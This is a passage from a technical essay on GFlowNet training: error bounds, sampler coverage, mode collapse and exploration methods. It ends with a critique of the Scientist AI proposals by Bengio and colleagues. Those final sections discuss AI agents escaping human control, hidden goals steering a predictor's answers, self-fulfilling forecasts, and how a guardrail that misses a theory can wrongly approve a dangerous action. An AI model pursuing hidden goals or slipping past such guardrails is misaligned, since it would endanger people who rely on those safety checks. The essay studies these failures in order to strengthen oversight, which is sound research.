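Hu and colleagues proved a bound that makes this dependence on the sampler explicit. It limits the symmetric KL divergence, the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the sampled distribution π and the target distribution π*:

KL(π ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ c · √(2 · C · L)

L is the average balance loss, which in their paper includes a factor of one half. For trajectory balance, the other two quantities compare the policy's path probabilities P_F(τ) with the correct ones, P*(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x) / Z:

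- **Total disagreement, c.** This is the sum of |P_F(τ) − P*(τ)| over all paths, and it is never more than 2.
- **Coverage factor, C.** Each path has a share of the total disagreement, |P_F(τ) − P*(τ)| / c. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a path's share to the probability that the training sampler draws that path.

In the example, the policy assigns 0.208 too much probability to each of three paths and 0.624 too little to the path to x3, so c = 1.248. The path to x3 accounts for half of the total disagreement, and the sampler draws it with probability 0.0001, so C = 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. With L = 0.0055/2, the bound is 1.248 × √(5,000 × 0.0055), or about 6.5. The true symmetric divergence is about 4.6.

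The proof starts from the identity

KL(P_F ‖ P*) + KL(P* ‖ P_F) = Σ [P_F(τ) − P*(τ)] · log [P_F(τ) / P*(τ)].

The logarithm on the right equals the path's balance residual plus log(Z/Ẑ). The second term is the same for every path, and the differences P_F − P* sum to zero, so the unknown Z cancels. This leaves the sum of the residuals, each weighted by the disagreement on its path. In the example, this sum is almost entirely 0.624 × 7.4 = 4.6, the exact divergence. The rest of the proof replaces the weighted sum with the root of a weighted mean square, which loosens the bound from 4.6 to 6.5, and then replaces the disagreement weights with the sampler's probabilities, which introduces the factor C. When several paths lead to one object, the divergence over objects is at most the divergence over paths, so the bound still applies.

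The following table uses the same faulty network and varies only how often the training sampler draws x3. The sampler splits the remaining draws evenly among the other paths.

| Probability of drawing x3 | Mean squared residual | Coverage factor | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite | none |
| 0.0001 | 0.0055 | 5,000 | 6.5 |
| 0.001 (on-policy) | 0.055 | 500 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 13.8 | 2 | 6.5 |

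The network is equally wrong in every row, and the bound is the same wherever it exists. Better coverage raises the loss enough to reveal the error. In the first row, as in the earlier case of the missing path, the sampler never draws a path on which the network is wrong, so the coverage factor is infinite and the theorem gives no bound, however small the loss.

For a fixed coverage factor and total disagreement, the bound falls with the square root of the loss, so making the bound 10 times smaller requires a loss 100 times smaller. Versions of the theorem for the other losses use edges, states or segments instead of whole paths. For detailed balance and flow matching, c can be as large as twice the maximum path length. This bound therefore also depends on path length, though less severely than the uniform bound, which has path length in its exponent.

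The theorem cannot serve as a test for two reasons. First, computing the coverage factor requires the correct path probabilities, which the network is being trained to learn. Second, the theorem concerns the true average loss under the sampler, and Hu and colleagues caution that good coverage alone does not justify substituting an average over a finite sample. In the second row of the table, for example, a sample of 10,000 paths has a 37 per cent chance of missing x3 and giving the same loss as the first row.

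*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* gives an earlier bound of a similar form. It limits the total variation distance by the square root of an average squared log ratio, multiplied by a factor that grows as the sampler's distribution over finished objects moves away from uniform. Da Silva and colleagues use the bound to explain why their network failed on sets containing element 1, which the training sampler could never add. They warn that the bound does not show that uniform sampling is best, because it ignores how hard the loss is to minimize.

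Their log ratio compares P_F with the normalized target, so it requires the true Z. In the example, using the true Z would raise the average squared log ratio from 0.0055 to 0.96, because the policy takes each of the three common paths about 2.7 times too often. The 0.0055 figure uses the network's estimate of Z, which at 3 is too low and hides this excess.

### Errors that gradients cannot correct

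Training can also stop at a positive loss because the network cannot represent the solution. Because states share parameters, small parameter changes can alter the residuals only in certain combinations. Hu and colleagues split the current residuals into a part that a small parameter change could cancel, to first order, and a leftover part. The leftover part contributes nothing to the gradient of the loss, so gradient descent can stop while that part remains, even if the sampler draws every path.

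The small network described earlier, which cannot distinguish a from b, illustrates this. Its adjustable quantities are the probability of stepping from the start to a, a single probability r of stepping to x2 from either a or b, and Ẑ. The backward policy is uniform, and the sampler draws all four paths equally often.

Raising Ẑ raises all four residuals equally. Changing the first step moves the residuals of the two paths through a in the opposite direction from those of the two paths through b, and changing r does the same for the two paths to x2 and the other two. None of these changes can produce the pattern +, −, +, − on the paths in the order of the original table. The correct solution requires a change with this pattern, because the reward of x3 is 5 times the backward side of the other paths. The part of each residual that these changes cannot remove has size log 5 / 4 = 0.402, whatever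 the values of the three quantities.

Training ends when only this leftover remains:

| Path | Correct probability | Learned probability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → a → x1 | 0.125 | 0.214 | +0.402 |
| start → a → x2 | 0.125 | 0.095 | −0.402 |
| start → b → x2 | 0.125 | 0.214 | +0.402 |
| start → b → x3 | 0.625 | 0.477 | −0.402 |

The network has learned Ẑ = 7.0 and r = 0.31, and the total variation distance from the posterior is 0.15. The gradient is zero, so longer training would not reduce this distance.

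Hu and colleagues extend their theorem to this situation. The symmetric divergence is at most

c · (√C · ε + (M/λ) · the size of the gradient),

where ε is the largest root-mean-square leftover over the possible parameter settings. M measures how strongly the parameters affect the residuals on paths where the network is wrong, and λ measures the weakest effect that any useful change of parameters has on the sampled residuals. If λ is very small, a nearly flat loss can hide a large error that training could still correct. At the end point in the table the gradient is zero, ε is 0.402 and C is 1.67, so the bound is 0.18. The true divergence is 0.10.

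The leftover vanishes when every flow and policy value has its own parameter, but real networks share parameters. In their study of flow imbalance, Da Silva and colleagues give an example from the graph neural networks that many GFlowNets use to build molecules and other graphs. The usual type computes each node's description from those of its neighbours, and it cannot distinguish certain pairs of nodes. If the network cannot distinguish between two places to add an edge, it must give both steps the same probability, even when they lead to different graphs with different rewards.

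They tested this on four small problems. In each, the starting graph has eight nodes with three neighbours each, and adding one of two possible edges completes it. The two completed graphs have rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. Even after training, a standard network sampled them equally often, a total variation distance of 0.4 from the target. A network that also received a description of each possible next graph learned the right probabilities.

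Limited capacity also keeps the convergence bounds of Hu and colleagues from reaching zero. With a fixed sampler and a suitably decreasing learning rate, the expected loss after T steps is at most a constant times ε² + 1/T, and the expected symmetric divergence is at most a constant times ε + 1/√T. Similar rates hold if the sampler changes in a controlled way during training. These results apply to the final network, whereas many convergence theorems cover only the best network seen during training.

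The paper is purely theoretical, and its guarantees assume adequate coverage, a λ that stays above zero throughout training, and controlled changes in the sampler and any separately trained backward policy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks. Until someone checks them, the theorems are more useful for identifying possible errors in a trained network than for ruling them out.

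### How many samples training needs

Yu studies the same problem by asking how many sampled paths a GFlowNet needs to reach a given accuracy. The results use different losses from the ones GFlowNet software normally minimizes. For detailed balance and trajectory balance, Yu subtracts 1 from the ratio of the two sides and squares the result, instead of squaring the logarithm of the ratio.

This matters most for neglected hypotheses. On the path to x3 in the faulty network, the ratio is 0.0006, so Yu's loss is about 1, compared with 55 for the squared logarithm. Yu's loss cannot exceed 1 for any underestimate. If the sampler draws x3 once in 10,000 times, the average loss is 0.0001 instead of 0.0055, which makes the missing hypothesis even harder to notice. For an overestimate by a factor of 1,000, Yu's loss is nearly a million and the squared logarithm is 48. Hu and colleagues therefore warn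 that convergence results for one loss do not carry over to the other.

For trajectory balance, Yu estimates that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio between a path's target probability and its probability under the sampler. This ratio is also a coverage factor, but it depends only on the target and the sampler, whereas Hu and colleagues' factor also depends on where the current network is wrong. In the example, the ratio is 0.625/0.0001 = 6,250 for the sampler that rarely draws x3, and 2.5 for one that draws all four paths equally often. By this estimate, the second sampler would need about 1/2,500 as many samples. If the sampler never draws x3, the ratio is infinite.

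A second theorem estimates the number of samples from the size of the problem. To come within a total variation distance of ε with a probability of at least 1 − p, training needs a number of samples on the order of

|S| · L · log(|S|/p) / ε²,

where |S| is the number of states and L is the maximum path length. Halving the permitted error thus requires four times as many samples. For causal graphs with ten variables, the number of states alone is more than 10¹⁸, so no training run could come near this figure. The estimate leaves out any benefit from generalization to unvisited states.

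The theorem also assumes that at every point in training, the sampler visits each state with probability at least a fixed constant divided by |S|. This excludes unvisited states, although Yu calls the theorem's assumptions quite mild in practice. The assumption also fits poorly with on-policy training on a sharply peaked posterior. A policy that had learned such a posterior perfectly would visit poor hypotheses far less often than the average state, so it could meet the condition only with a very small constant.

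## How the choice of training sampler changes what is enforced

The error bounds take the training sampler as given, but anyone who trains a GFlowNet has to choose one. Each path has its own balance condition. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Malkin, Lahlou and colleagues, 2023) describes the sampler as a set of weights on these conditions. A path sampled half the time counts 50 times as much as one sampled once in 100 draws. If the network can meet every condition and trains for long enough, any sampler with full support leads to the same posterior. Otherwise, the weights determine how the remaining error is distributed across paths.

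For example, when the sampler drew all four paths equally often, the small network that cannot distinguish a from b ended training with a residual of size 0.40 on each path. If 70 per cent of the draws instead go to the path to x3 and 10 per cent to each of the others, training ends with a residual of −0.07 on the path to x3 and residuals of size 0.51 on the other three. The probability of x3 rises from 0.48 to 0.54, and the total variation distance from the posterior falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

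### On-policy sampling and the reverse KL divergence

On-policy training with trajectory balance, as noted earlier, moves the forward policy along the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, KL(P_F ‖ P*), and so tends to settle on modes it has already found. Malkin and colleagues show that the average loss gradient is exactly twice the gradient of the divergence, and *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* has a short proof:

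1. The gradient of a squared residual is 2 × the residual × the gradient of log P_F(τ).
2. The residual equals log [P_F(τ) / P*(τ)] + log(Ẑ/Z). The second term is the same for every path. It averages out because the gradient of log P_F(τ) has a mean of zero over the policy's own samples, as the probabilities always sum to 1.
3. What remains is twice the average of log [P_F(τ) / P*(τ)] × the gradient of log P_F(τ), which is twice the gradient of the reverse divergence.

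The match therefore holds even when the estimate of Z is wrong. It applies only to the forward policy, because the on-policy gradient for a learned backward policy corresponds to a different quantity.

Because step 3 averages over the policy's own samples, each path's influence on the gradient is multiplied by its current probability. Suppose each path in the example has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under the uniform policy, the gradient pushes up the score of the path to x3 with a strength of 0.30. In the faulty network from the previous section, which gives that path a probability of 0.001, the strength is only 0.0074, although the error is far larger. With the forward divergence, the strength would increase with the error, from 0.375 to 0.624, but computing its gradient requires samples from the correct distribution.

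*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how slowly on-policy training can find a distant reward. The policy moves along a chain of about 100 states and may stop at any of them. Stopping at the first or last state earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1. An untrained policy reaches the last state with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and learning to stop at the first state makes reaching the last one even less likely. On-policy training discovered the last state only after about 190,000 paths. Malek and colleagues report that random steps and tempering were not enough to solve the problem.

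### Random steps, replay buffers and known objects

A variational method that trains on samples from a distribution other than the model's own normally has to reweight each sample by a ratio of probabilities, and these weights make the gradient noisy when the two distributions differ. Malkin and colleagues point out that balance losses need no such weights, because a correct model has zero residual on every path, whatever distribution the path came from. A GFlowNet can therefore train on paths from almost any source.

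The table compares several sources for the faulty network.

| Training sampler | Probability of drawing the path to x3 |
|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.001 |
| Uniform mixing, 10% random steps | 0.018 |
| Tempering, square root of each step's probability | 0.022 |
| Replay buffer that holds only x1 and x2 | 0 |
| Backward sampling from x1, x2 and x3, equally often | 0.333 |

**Uniform mixing**, also called ε-greedy exploration, replaces each step with a random one with a small probability ε. It works here because only one step on the path to x3 is very unlikely. If a missing mode lies behind ten unlikely two-way choices, 10 per cent random steps give each choice a probability of about 0.05 and the whole path about 10⁻¹³. *Avoid What You Know* explains that uniform mixing fails once a policy has nearly collapsed because neither the policy nor the random steps reach the missing region often enough.

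Tempering flattens the policy's distribution at each step. Taking the square root of the probabilities and rescaling them turns a one-in-a-million step into roughly a one-in-a-thousand step, but ten such steps in a row still have a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰.

**A replay buffer** stores finished objects for reuse in training, often favouring those with a high reward or loss. The program usually stores only the object and draws a new path to it from the backward policy. One visit to x3 is then enough to keep its balance condition in training, but a buffer cannot supply an object that no sampler has built.

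**Backward sampling** starts from known finished objects, such as a list of molecules, and follows the backward policy to the start state. It can sample every route the backward policy allows to those objects. This would fix the earlier case in which the sampler reached x2 only through a, because half of the backward walks from x2 would go through b. But it never samples routes to objects missing from the list, so if the list contained only x1 and x2, every Z of at least 3 would still be a solution.

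### A teacher trained on the network's errors

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, train a second GFlowNet to supply paths on which the first has a high loss. They call the main network the Student and the second one the Teacher. The logarithm of the Teacher's reward for an object x is

log [ε + w · (Student's residual)²] + α · log R(x).

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the reward positive, and α sets how strongly the Teacher favours high-reward objects. The weight w is 20 if the Student takes the path too rarely and 1 otherwise. The formula averages the first term over backward paths to x, which the program estimates from a single path. Each training round has four steps:

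1. The program chooses the Student, the Teacher or a replay buffer as the source of a batch of paths.
2. It queries the reward of each object and computes the Student's residual on each path.
3. Both networks take a gradient step on their own trajectory-balance loss, the Student with reward R and the Teacher with the reward above.
4. The program adds the finished objects to the buffer.

In the faulty network, the squared residual on the path to x3 is 55, so w raises it to 1,100. On the other paths it is about one millionth. A well-trained Teacher would therefore build x3 nearly every time. As the Student improves, this signal disappears. If both networks reach their optimum, the Student samples correctly and the Teacher samples in proportion to R^α.

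Kim and colleagues tested the method on grids designed to mislead a sampler. Low-reward walls surround the highest-reward cells, and a region of moderate reward in the middle attracts the policy. The table gives averages over five runs for two of the four grids. The L1 distance is between the sampled and target distributions, so lower is better.

| Training sampler | Best cells found, 256 × 256 | L1 distance (× 10⁻⁵) | Best cells found, 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 | L1 distance (× 10⁻⁶) |
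|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 734 | 1.74 | 17 | 1.635 |
| Uniform mixing | 673 | 1.75 | 24 | 1.634 |
| Novelty bonus added to the reward | 1,045 | 1.55 | 25 | 1.664 |
| Replay of high-reward objects | 2,165 | 1.55 | 120 | 1.648 |
| Replay of high-loss objects | 2,055 | 1.71 | 47 | 1.639 |
| Teacher | 2,453 | 0.94 | 247 | 1.634 |

On the two-dimensional grid, the Teacher improved both measures. On the four-dimensional grid, it found about 15 times as many of the best cells as on-policy training, but the L1 distance hardly changed. That grid has 1,296 best cells according to the reward formula, so the Teacher missed more than four fifths of them. Finding the best cells also doesn't guarantee sampling them in the right proportions. On a smaller 128 × 128 grid, replaying high-reward objects found all 676 best cells, but the L1 distance was about twice that of on-policy training.

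The learned distribution improved most clearly on a continuous task with 25 separate peaks. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples would have to move to match the target, was 4.64 with on-policy training, 1.87 with replay of high-loss objects and 0.86 with the Teacher.

### A simpler loss-guided agent

Malek and colleagues use the same idea with a simpler reward. Their auxiliary GFlowNet trains on R + λL, where L is the main network's loss and λ sets its weight. The main network then trains on a mixture of its own paths and the auxiliary network's. With λ = 1 and the faulty network from the example as the main network, the auxiliary rewards for the three hypotheses would be about 1, 2 and 60, so a well-trained auxiliary network would build x3 about 95 per cent of the time.

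On three ordinary grids, this method had a slightly lower L1 distance than Adaptive Teachers, but the differences were smaller than the spread across its three runs. Malek and colleagues report that Adaptive Teachers often became numerically unstable when they changed its settings. On a 128 × 128 grid with sparse rewards, their method had an L1 distance of 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 91.6 × 10⁻⁶ for on-policy training. Sibling Augmented GFlowNets, whose second network earns a bonus for novelty, reached 7.1 × 10⁻⁶.

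The largest gains came in generating strings of balanced parentheses. At length 40, on-policy training found 89 different valid strings, the novelty method 102 and the loss-guided method 7,746. The total probability given to valid strings was off by 0.02 with the loss-guided method, compared with 0.99 with on-policy training and 0.98 with the novelty method.

The gap at length 24 between on-policy training (15,309 valid strings) and the loss-guided method (7,770) may only reflect a difference in the number of draws. A nearly perfect sampler would produce about this many of the 208,012 valid strings in 16,000 and 8,000 draws, respectively. The paper describes 16,000 draws for every method, but its figures suggest that the loss-guided method had only half as many. If so, both methods had learned the task almost perfectly at this length. The on-policy results for lengths 16 and 32 are identical,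 so one of them may be an error.

The results for Bayesian inference are much weaker. Malek and colleagues trained networks to infer causal graphs with up to 13 variables and measured how well the predicted probabilities separated real arrows from absent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 13 variables, a better search for high loss made little difference. The loss-guided method scored 0.57, the novelty method 0.55 and on-policy training 0.56, with spreads of 0.04 to 0.07.

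### Excluding what the network already covers

A reward that adds loss to the original reward can still send the second network to regions that the first has already learned. *Avoid What You Know* proposes Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), which requires the second network, the explorer, to avoid those regions. ACE compares the main network's induced reward for each object, Ẑ · π(x), with the true reward. An object is over-allocated if its induced reward is at least α · R(x), and under-allocated otherwise. The threshold α is not the exponent in the Teacher's reward.

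The explorer trains to satisfy a condition called divergent trajectory balance. On paths to under-allocated objects, its forward side must equal its backward side, with R(x)^β as the reward. On all other paths, its forward side must be zero. One loss covers both cases:

L = ( log [ forward side / backward side + I ] )²

I is 1 for over-allocated objects and 0 for the rest. When I = 0, the loss is ordinary trajectory balance. When I = 1, the loss is zero only if the forward side is zero.

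In the faulty network, the induced reward of x3 is 0.003, which is below its threshold of 1 at α = 0.2, so x3 is under-allocated, while x1 and x2 are over-allocated. At zero loss with β = 1, the explorer builds only x3. ACE weights the training paths by the two networks' normalizing constants, which are 3 for the main network and 5 for the explorer. The main network's paths therefore get 3/8 of the weight and the explorer's get 5/8, which happens to be the correct probability of x3.

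The paper also considers collapse, where both networks build only objects from the same set. It proves that if both satisfy trajectory balance on that set and α is below 1, the average gradient pushes the explorer to build objects outside it. The strength of this push is log 2 times the gradient of the probability of leaving the set. The result does not guarantee how fast the explorer escapes. With a softmax output, the gradient of the leaving probability shrinks as that probability approaches zero. If the probability is 0.001, a single score that controls it receives a push of only 0.0007.

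ACE fitted the target better than uniform mixing, Adaptive Teachers and the novelty method on a small grid and on random-walk tasks. It also found good objects faster in sequence-design, bit-string and knapsack problems. In a search for antimicrobial peptides of up to ten amino acids, it found about ten times as many distinct candidates that a classifier rated at least 95 per cent likely to be active.

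### How an adaptive sampler can hide errors

When the sampler depends on the network's parameters, training can lower the average loss in two ways. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (October 2026) separates them by taking the full gradient:

gradient of the average loss = average of the loss gradients + average of (loss × gradient of the sampler's log-probability)

The first term corrects balance errors on the sampled paths. Gradient descent on the second term makes high-loss paths rarer, which lowers the average loss without correcting the errors. The faulty network has an on-policy loss of 0.055, almost all from x3. Lowering the probability of x3 from 0.001 to 0.0001 without changing Ẑ would reduce the loss to about 0.009, even though the posterior would get worse. Standard training avoids this by treating the sampler as fixed during each update and using only the first term.

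A separate adversarial sampler reverses the second term to seek high-loss paths. The paper examines whether a single network could do the same by correcting its errors and raising the probability of high-loss paths in one update. Reversing the sign for every path does not work, because the reversed term adds probability to paths that already have too much, so their error grows and training can stop at a wrong distribution. The paper's method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, applies the reversed term only to paths with negative residuals, which have too little probability.

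The paper proves that this version converges to the correct distribution when trained on-policy. The proof assumes that every path has its own adjustable score and that each update uses exact averages, so it does not cover shared parameters or paths missing from a finite sample. In the faulty network, the extra term makes the total push toward x3 nearly five times as strong. But that push is still multiplied by the path's probability of 0.001, and it acts only when the sampler draws the path.

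The experiments compared the method with several predecessors, using four runs for each. On a two-ring target, the method's total variation distance was 0.110, compared with 0.639 for trajectory balance. The table shows how many distinct qualifying peptides each method found.

| Method | Peptides found |
|---|---|
| Negative Reinforce Dynamics | 11,637 |
| ACE | 2,674 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 218 |
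| Trajectory balance with uniform mixing | 111 |
| Sibling Augmented GFlowNet | 81 |

ACE did better than the new method in one of the four runs. Among the other tasks, ACE had the highest average on four sequence tasks, Adaptive Teacher on a fifth, and ordinary trajectory balance on both bag-filling tasks.

### Convergence while the sampler moves

An adaptive sampler keeps changing the loss that training is trying to minimize. Hu and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, give a condition under which training still makes progress. It limits the drift of the sampler:

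ρ = C · K / √λ < 1

C measures how strongly the loss changes with the sampler, relative to the square root of the loss. K measures how far the sampler moves compared with the network's gradient step. As before, λ measures the weakest effect that any useful parameter change has on the sampled residuals.

The condition comes from comparing how much a gradient step lowers the balance loss L with how much the resulting change in the sampler can raise it. Let g be the size of the gradient and η the learning rate. To first order, the step lowers L by ηg², and the change in the sampler raises it by at most C · √(2L) · K · η · g. If the network can correct all its residuals, √(2L) is at most g/√λ, so the increase is at most ρηg². When ρ is below 1, the decrease outweighs the increase, and the convergence rates for a fixed sampler still hold, up to constants and with a suitable learning rate.

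In on-policy training, the sampler copies every parameter update, so K = 1. If C = 0.5 and λ = 0.04, then ρ = 2.5 and the theorem does not apply. Moving the sampler only a third as far at each step would lower ρ to 0.83, which is small enough for the theorem to apply. Hu and colleagues suggest damping or delaying the sampler's updates to reduce K, and using uniform mixing, tempering or replay to reduce C. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can still converge when ρ is above 1.

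A low ρ is not evidence of good coverage. A fixed sampler that never draws x3 has ρ = 0, so Hu and colleagues still need a separate limit on the coverage factor.

Separate explorers also fit the theorem poorly, because it assumes that the sampler's average movement shrinks to zero with the main network's gradient. When the main network has collapsed and balances every path it draws, this gradient is zero, but the explorer must keep moving to find the missing region.

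### Missing modes that give no signal

All these methods use the loss to guide sampling, and computing the loss on a path requires the reward of its endpoint. If nobody has evaluated an object, the second network can only predict its loss by generalizing from other objects. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage over a replay buffer, because a Teacher can direct the search to objects that no sampler has built. Malek and colleagues also credit generalization for their results with parentheses, where the rules for valid strings form a pattern that a network can learn. But if the second network wrongly predicts a low loss in some region, it samples few paths there, and training may never correct the error.

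None of these methods can direct sampling toward a high-reward string if no pattern in the rewards points to it. Suppose that all 2¹²⁰ strings of 120 bits have a reward of 1, except for one string with a reward of 2¹²⁰. A network that samples uniformly, with Ẑ = 2¹²⁰, has zero residual on every path but one, yet it misses about half of the target distribution. The chance that a million random evaluations include the exceptional string is about 10⁻³⁰. Until one does, every string that the Teacher and the loss-guided agent evaluate has the same reward, and Negative Reinforce Dynamics has no negative residual to act on. ACE's explorer would find nothing under-allocated, and its normalizing constant would fall toward zero, as it does when the main network is correct.

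## Balance objectives in the Scientist AI proposals

When a GFlowNet searching for drugs fails to find a mode, the laboratory misses some good candidates. The consequences are worse if a network that people rely on for warnings misses a theory that predicts a disaster. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggested GFlowNets for a role of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, could escape human control, and that a system trained only to explain data and estimate probabilities, which they call Scientist AI, would be safer.

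### The 2025 design

The world model, one of Scientist AI's two parts, generates theories that explain the observed data, and it should sample each theory with its posterior probability. A theory is a set of cause-and-effect statements in natural or formal language. Its prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, which favours short theories.

The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates the probability of Y given X. The correct value is the average of all the theories' predictions, each weighted by that theory's posterior probability. There are too many theories to compute this average directly, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly or wholly from synthetic examples that the world model generates.

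Suppose the three hypotheses in the running example are theories about a chemical plant, and we want to know whether opening a valve will cause an explosion. The probability of an explosion is 0.02 under x1 or x2 and 0.90 under x3. The correct answer is 3/8 × 0.02 + 5/8 × 0.90 = 0.57. A network that had missed x3 would output 0.02.

The difference matters because Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail would block the valve action if the estimate were 0.57 and allow it if the estimate were 0.02.

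The 2025 paper names GFlowNets as one way to train both parts, alongside diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into samples step by step. Its argument uses no equations, and it does not specify which balance loss to use. It also proposes using GFlowNets to sample short explanations that make an answer more certain, and to suggest experiments, with higher probability for those expected to yield more information.

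For posteriors over theories, the proposal builds on the work of Deleu and colleagues on causal graphs. It adds that such methods have so far handled only theories from specific domains, and only ones short enough for networks much smaller than those of frontier AI systems. For finding neglected theories, it cites Adaptive Teachers and Atanackovic and Bengio's study of hidden graphs. Both had mixed results, as described earlier. The Teacher still missed many of the best objects, and models that ranked unseen graphs well did not necessarily sample them correctly.

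### From zero loss to no hidden goals

The safety argument of the 2025 paper has four steps:

1. When the GFlowNet training loss is exactly zero, the network gives exactly the desired conditional probability.
2. This solution is unique, except when the condition has probability zero.
3. If each question has only one correct answer, the network has no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world. Several equally good answers would leave room for a hidden goal to influence the choice.
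4. More computing power brings the network closer to the unique solution, so the system becomes more trustworthy as it grows.

The last step is the main appeal. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with AI agents, which may be unable to discover a harmful way to earn a high reward until they reach a certain level of capability.

The earlier proof showed that Step 1 is correct if the loss is zero on every path. But if the sampler never draws the path to x3, every Z of at least 3 gives zero training loss, and each value of Z implies a different answer about the valve.

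| Learned Z | Probability of x3 | Estimated probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 8 (correct) | 0.625 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Step 2 therefore fails for the loss that training actually minimizes, unless the sampler covers every path.

This weakens step 3, but it does not show that Scientist AI would have hidden goals. In the example, the starting values and the way the network generalizes determine the row of the table, and neither has any evident connection to what happens at the plant. The argument was meant to rule out a hidden goal by leaving no freedom in the network's answers, but incomplete coverage leaves some. An arbitrary answer can also do damage without a hidden goal, because a guardrail that outputs 0.02 allows the explosion whatever the reason for the error.

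Step 4 depends on how the developers use the extra computing power. A larger network can remove errors caused by limited capacity. But further on-policy training leaves a fully collapsed network unchanged, and random steps may almost never reach a theory that requires many unlikely choices.

Bengio and colleagues also say that scaling is limited only by computation, not by data, because the world model can generate unlimited synthetic examples. However, an error in the world model can pass to the inference machine. A world model that has missed x3 generates no examples in which x3 is true, so the inference machine can fit its training examples perfectly and still output 0.02.

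Errors in the inference machine can also affect the world model. The 2025 paper notes that the machine may itself have to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory, which is part of the reward for training the world model. It predicts that the machine will underestimate the likelihood of theories that require a lot of computation. The paper presents this partly as a benefit, since it explains why scientists use chemistry for large molecules instead of solving the equations of quantum physics. But if the machine estimates the likelihood of x3 as 0.03 instead of 0.15, as in the earlier example, the world model can reach zero loss with complete coverage and still have the wrong posterior, because the reward is wrong. The estimated risk of an explosion then falls to 0.24.

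### Questions about near-impossible events

The exception in step 2 concerns conditions with probability zero. The conditional probability is then undefined, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because a hidden process could determine the answer without penalty. They compare it to the principle of explosion in logic, by which a contradiction implies every statement.

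Such questions can arise from another of the paper's safety measures. A published forecast can change the outcome, as when a prediction about an election influences voters. To prevent the system from choosing self-fulfilling forecasts, the paper suggests asking it what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This imagined situation may contradict what the system has learned about the real world, and may then have zero probability.

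Small estimation errors can also distort the answer when the condition is merely very unlikely. Suppose X has a probability of one in a million, and X and Y together have a probability of one in ten million, so the correct probability of Y given X is 0.1. If the network overestimates both probabilities by half a millionth, the answer becomes 0.4.

The proposed remedy is for the guardrail to reject any question whose condition is impossible or falls below a small probability threshold, especially if harm could result. This closes the loophole only if the network estimates the condition's probability correctly. A network that gives x3 a probability of 0.001 would refuse a question that begins "if x3 is true", although the correct probability is 5/8. That mistake is cautious. The plain question about the valve is more dangerous because its ordinary condition passes the filter and the answer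 is 0.02.

### Missed theories and the proposed remedies

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training can miss modes. They compare it to a blind person searching for mountains with only an altimeter, where each position on the map is a theory and its altitude is the theory's probability. The searcher can guess where other mountains lie from the pattern of those already found, but cannot be sure of finding them all without visiting every point. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it would take an infeasible amount of computing power to ensure that all valid theories are considered, and that scientific knowledge is provisional for the same reason.

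As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose giving the system all existing human theories and having it score each one by its prior and likelihood. In GFlowNet terms, this resembles backward sampling from a list of known objects, which does not help if nobody has thought of x3. They say the system would not overlook a theory that human scientists had already proposed, but acknowledge that it might still miss a better one.

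Bengio and colleagues treat slightly wrong details separately from missing theories. A network may find the right region of high probability but misjudge its peak, and for such errors they propose confidence intervals around the estimated probabilities. If the estimated chance of harm is 0.04 but the interval extends to 0.08, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 should block the action. They call this "computational uncertainty" because more computation can reduce it without more data.

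These intervals offer much less protection against a missing theory. One cited method, conformal prediction, sets the interval's width from a predictor's errors on test cases, and its standard guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution. If the world model supplies the test cases and has missed x3, the errors will look small and the interval around 0.02 will be narrow.

The 2025 paper also considers a theory with a hidden agenda, which explains the data but also encodes goals of its own. The main defence is the prior, under which ten extra bits of goal-directed instructions would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. Elaborate instructions would need many more bits. The instructions would also use up limited computing power, making the theory's predictions less accurate. This argument applies to the correct posterior, but a network that has missed the shorter theory without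 those goals never compares the two, so it does not apply the penalty.

### The 2026 Predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised design and develops the safety argument mathematically. The design's central component is the Predictor, Q. Given a context x and a statement y, it outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. The fixed training dataset and the prior determine this posterior.

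Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into facts and communication acts. Measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would learn more about the people who make it and would infer separately, from all the evidence, whether the Earth is flat.

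A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could help answer a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages its answers over the possibilities. For the question about the valve, the Explainer might propose "x3 is true". An accurate Predictor would give this statement a probability of 5/8. It would give the explosion a probability of 0.90 if the statement is true and 0.02 if it is false, for a weighted average of 0.57. If the Predictor's immediate answer had been 0.20, the two answers would conflict, and at least one would have to change.

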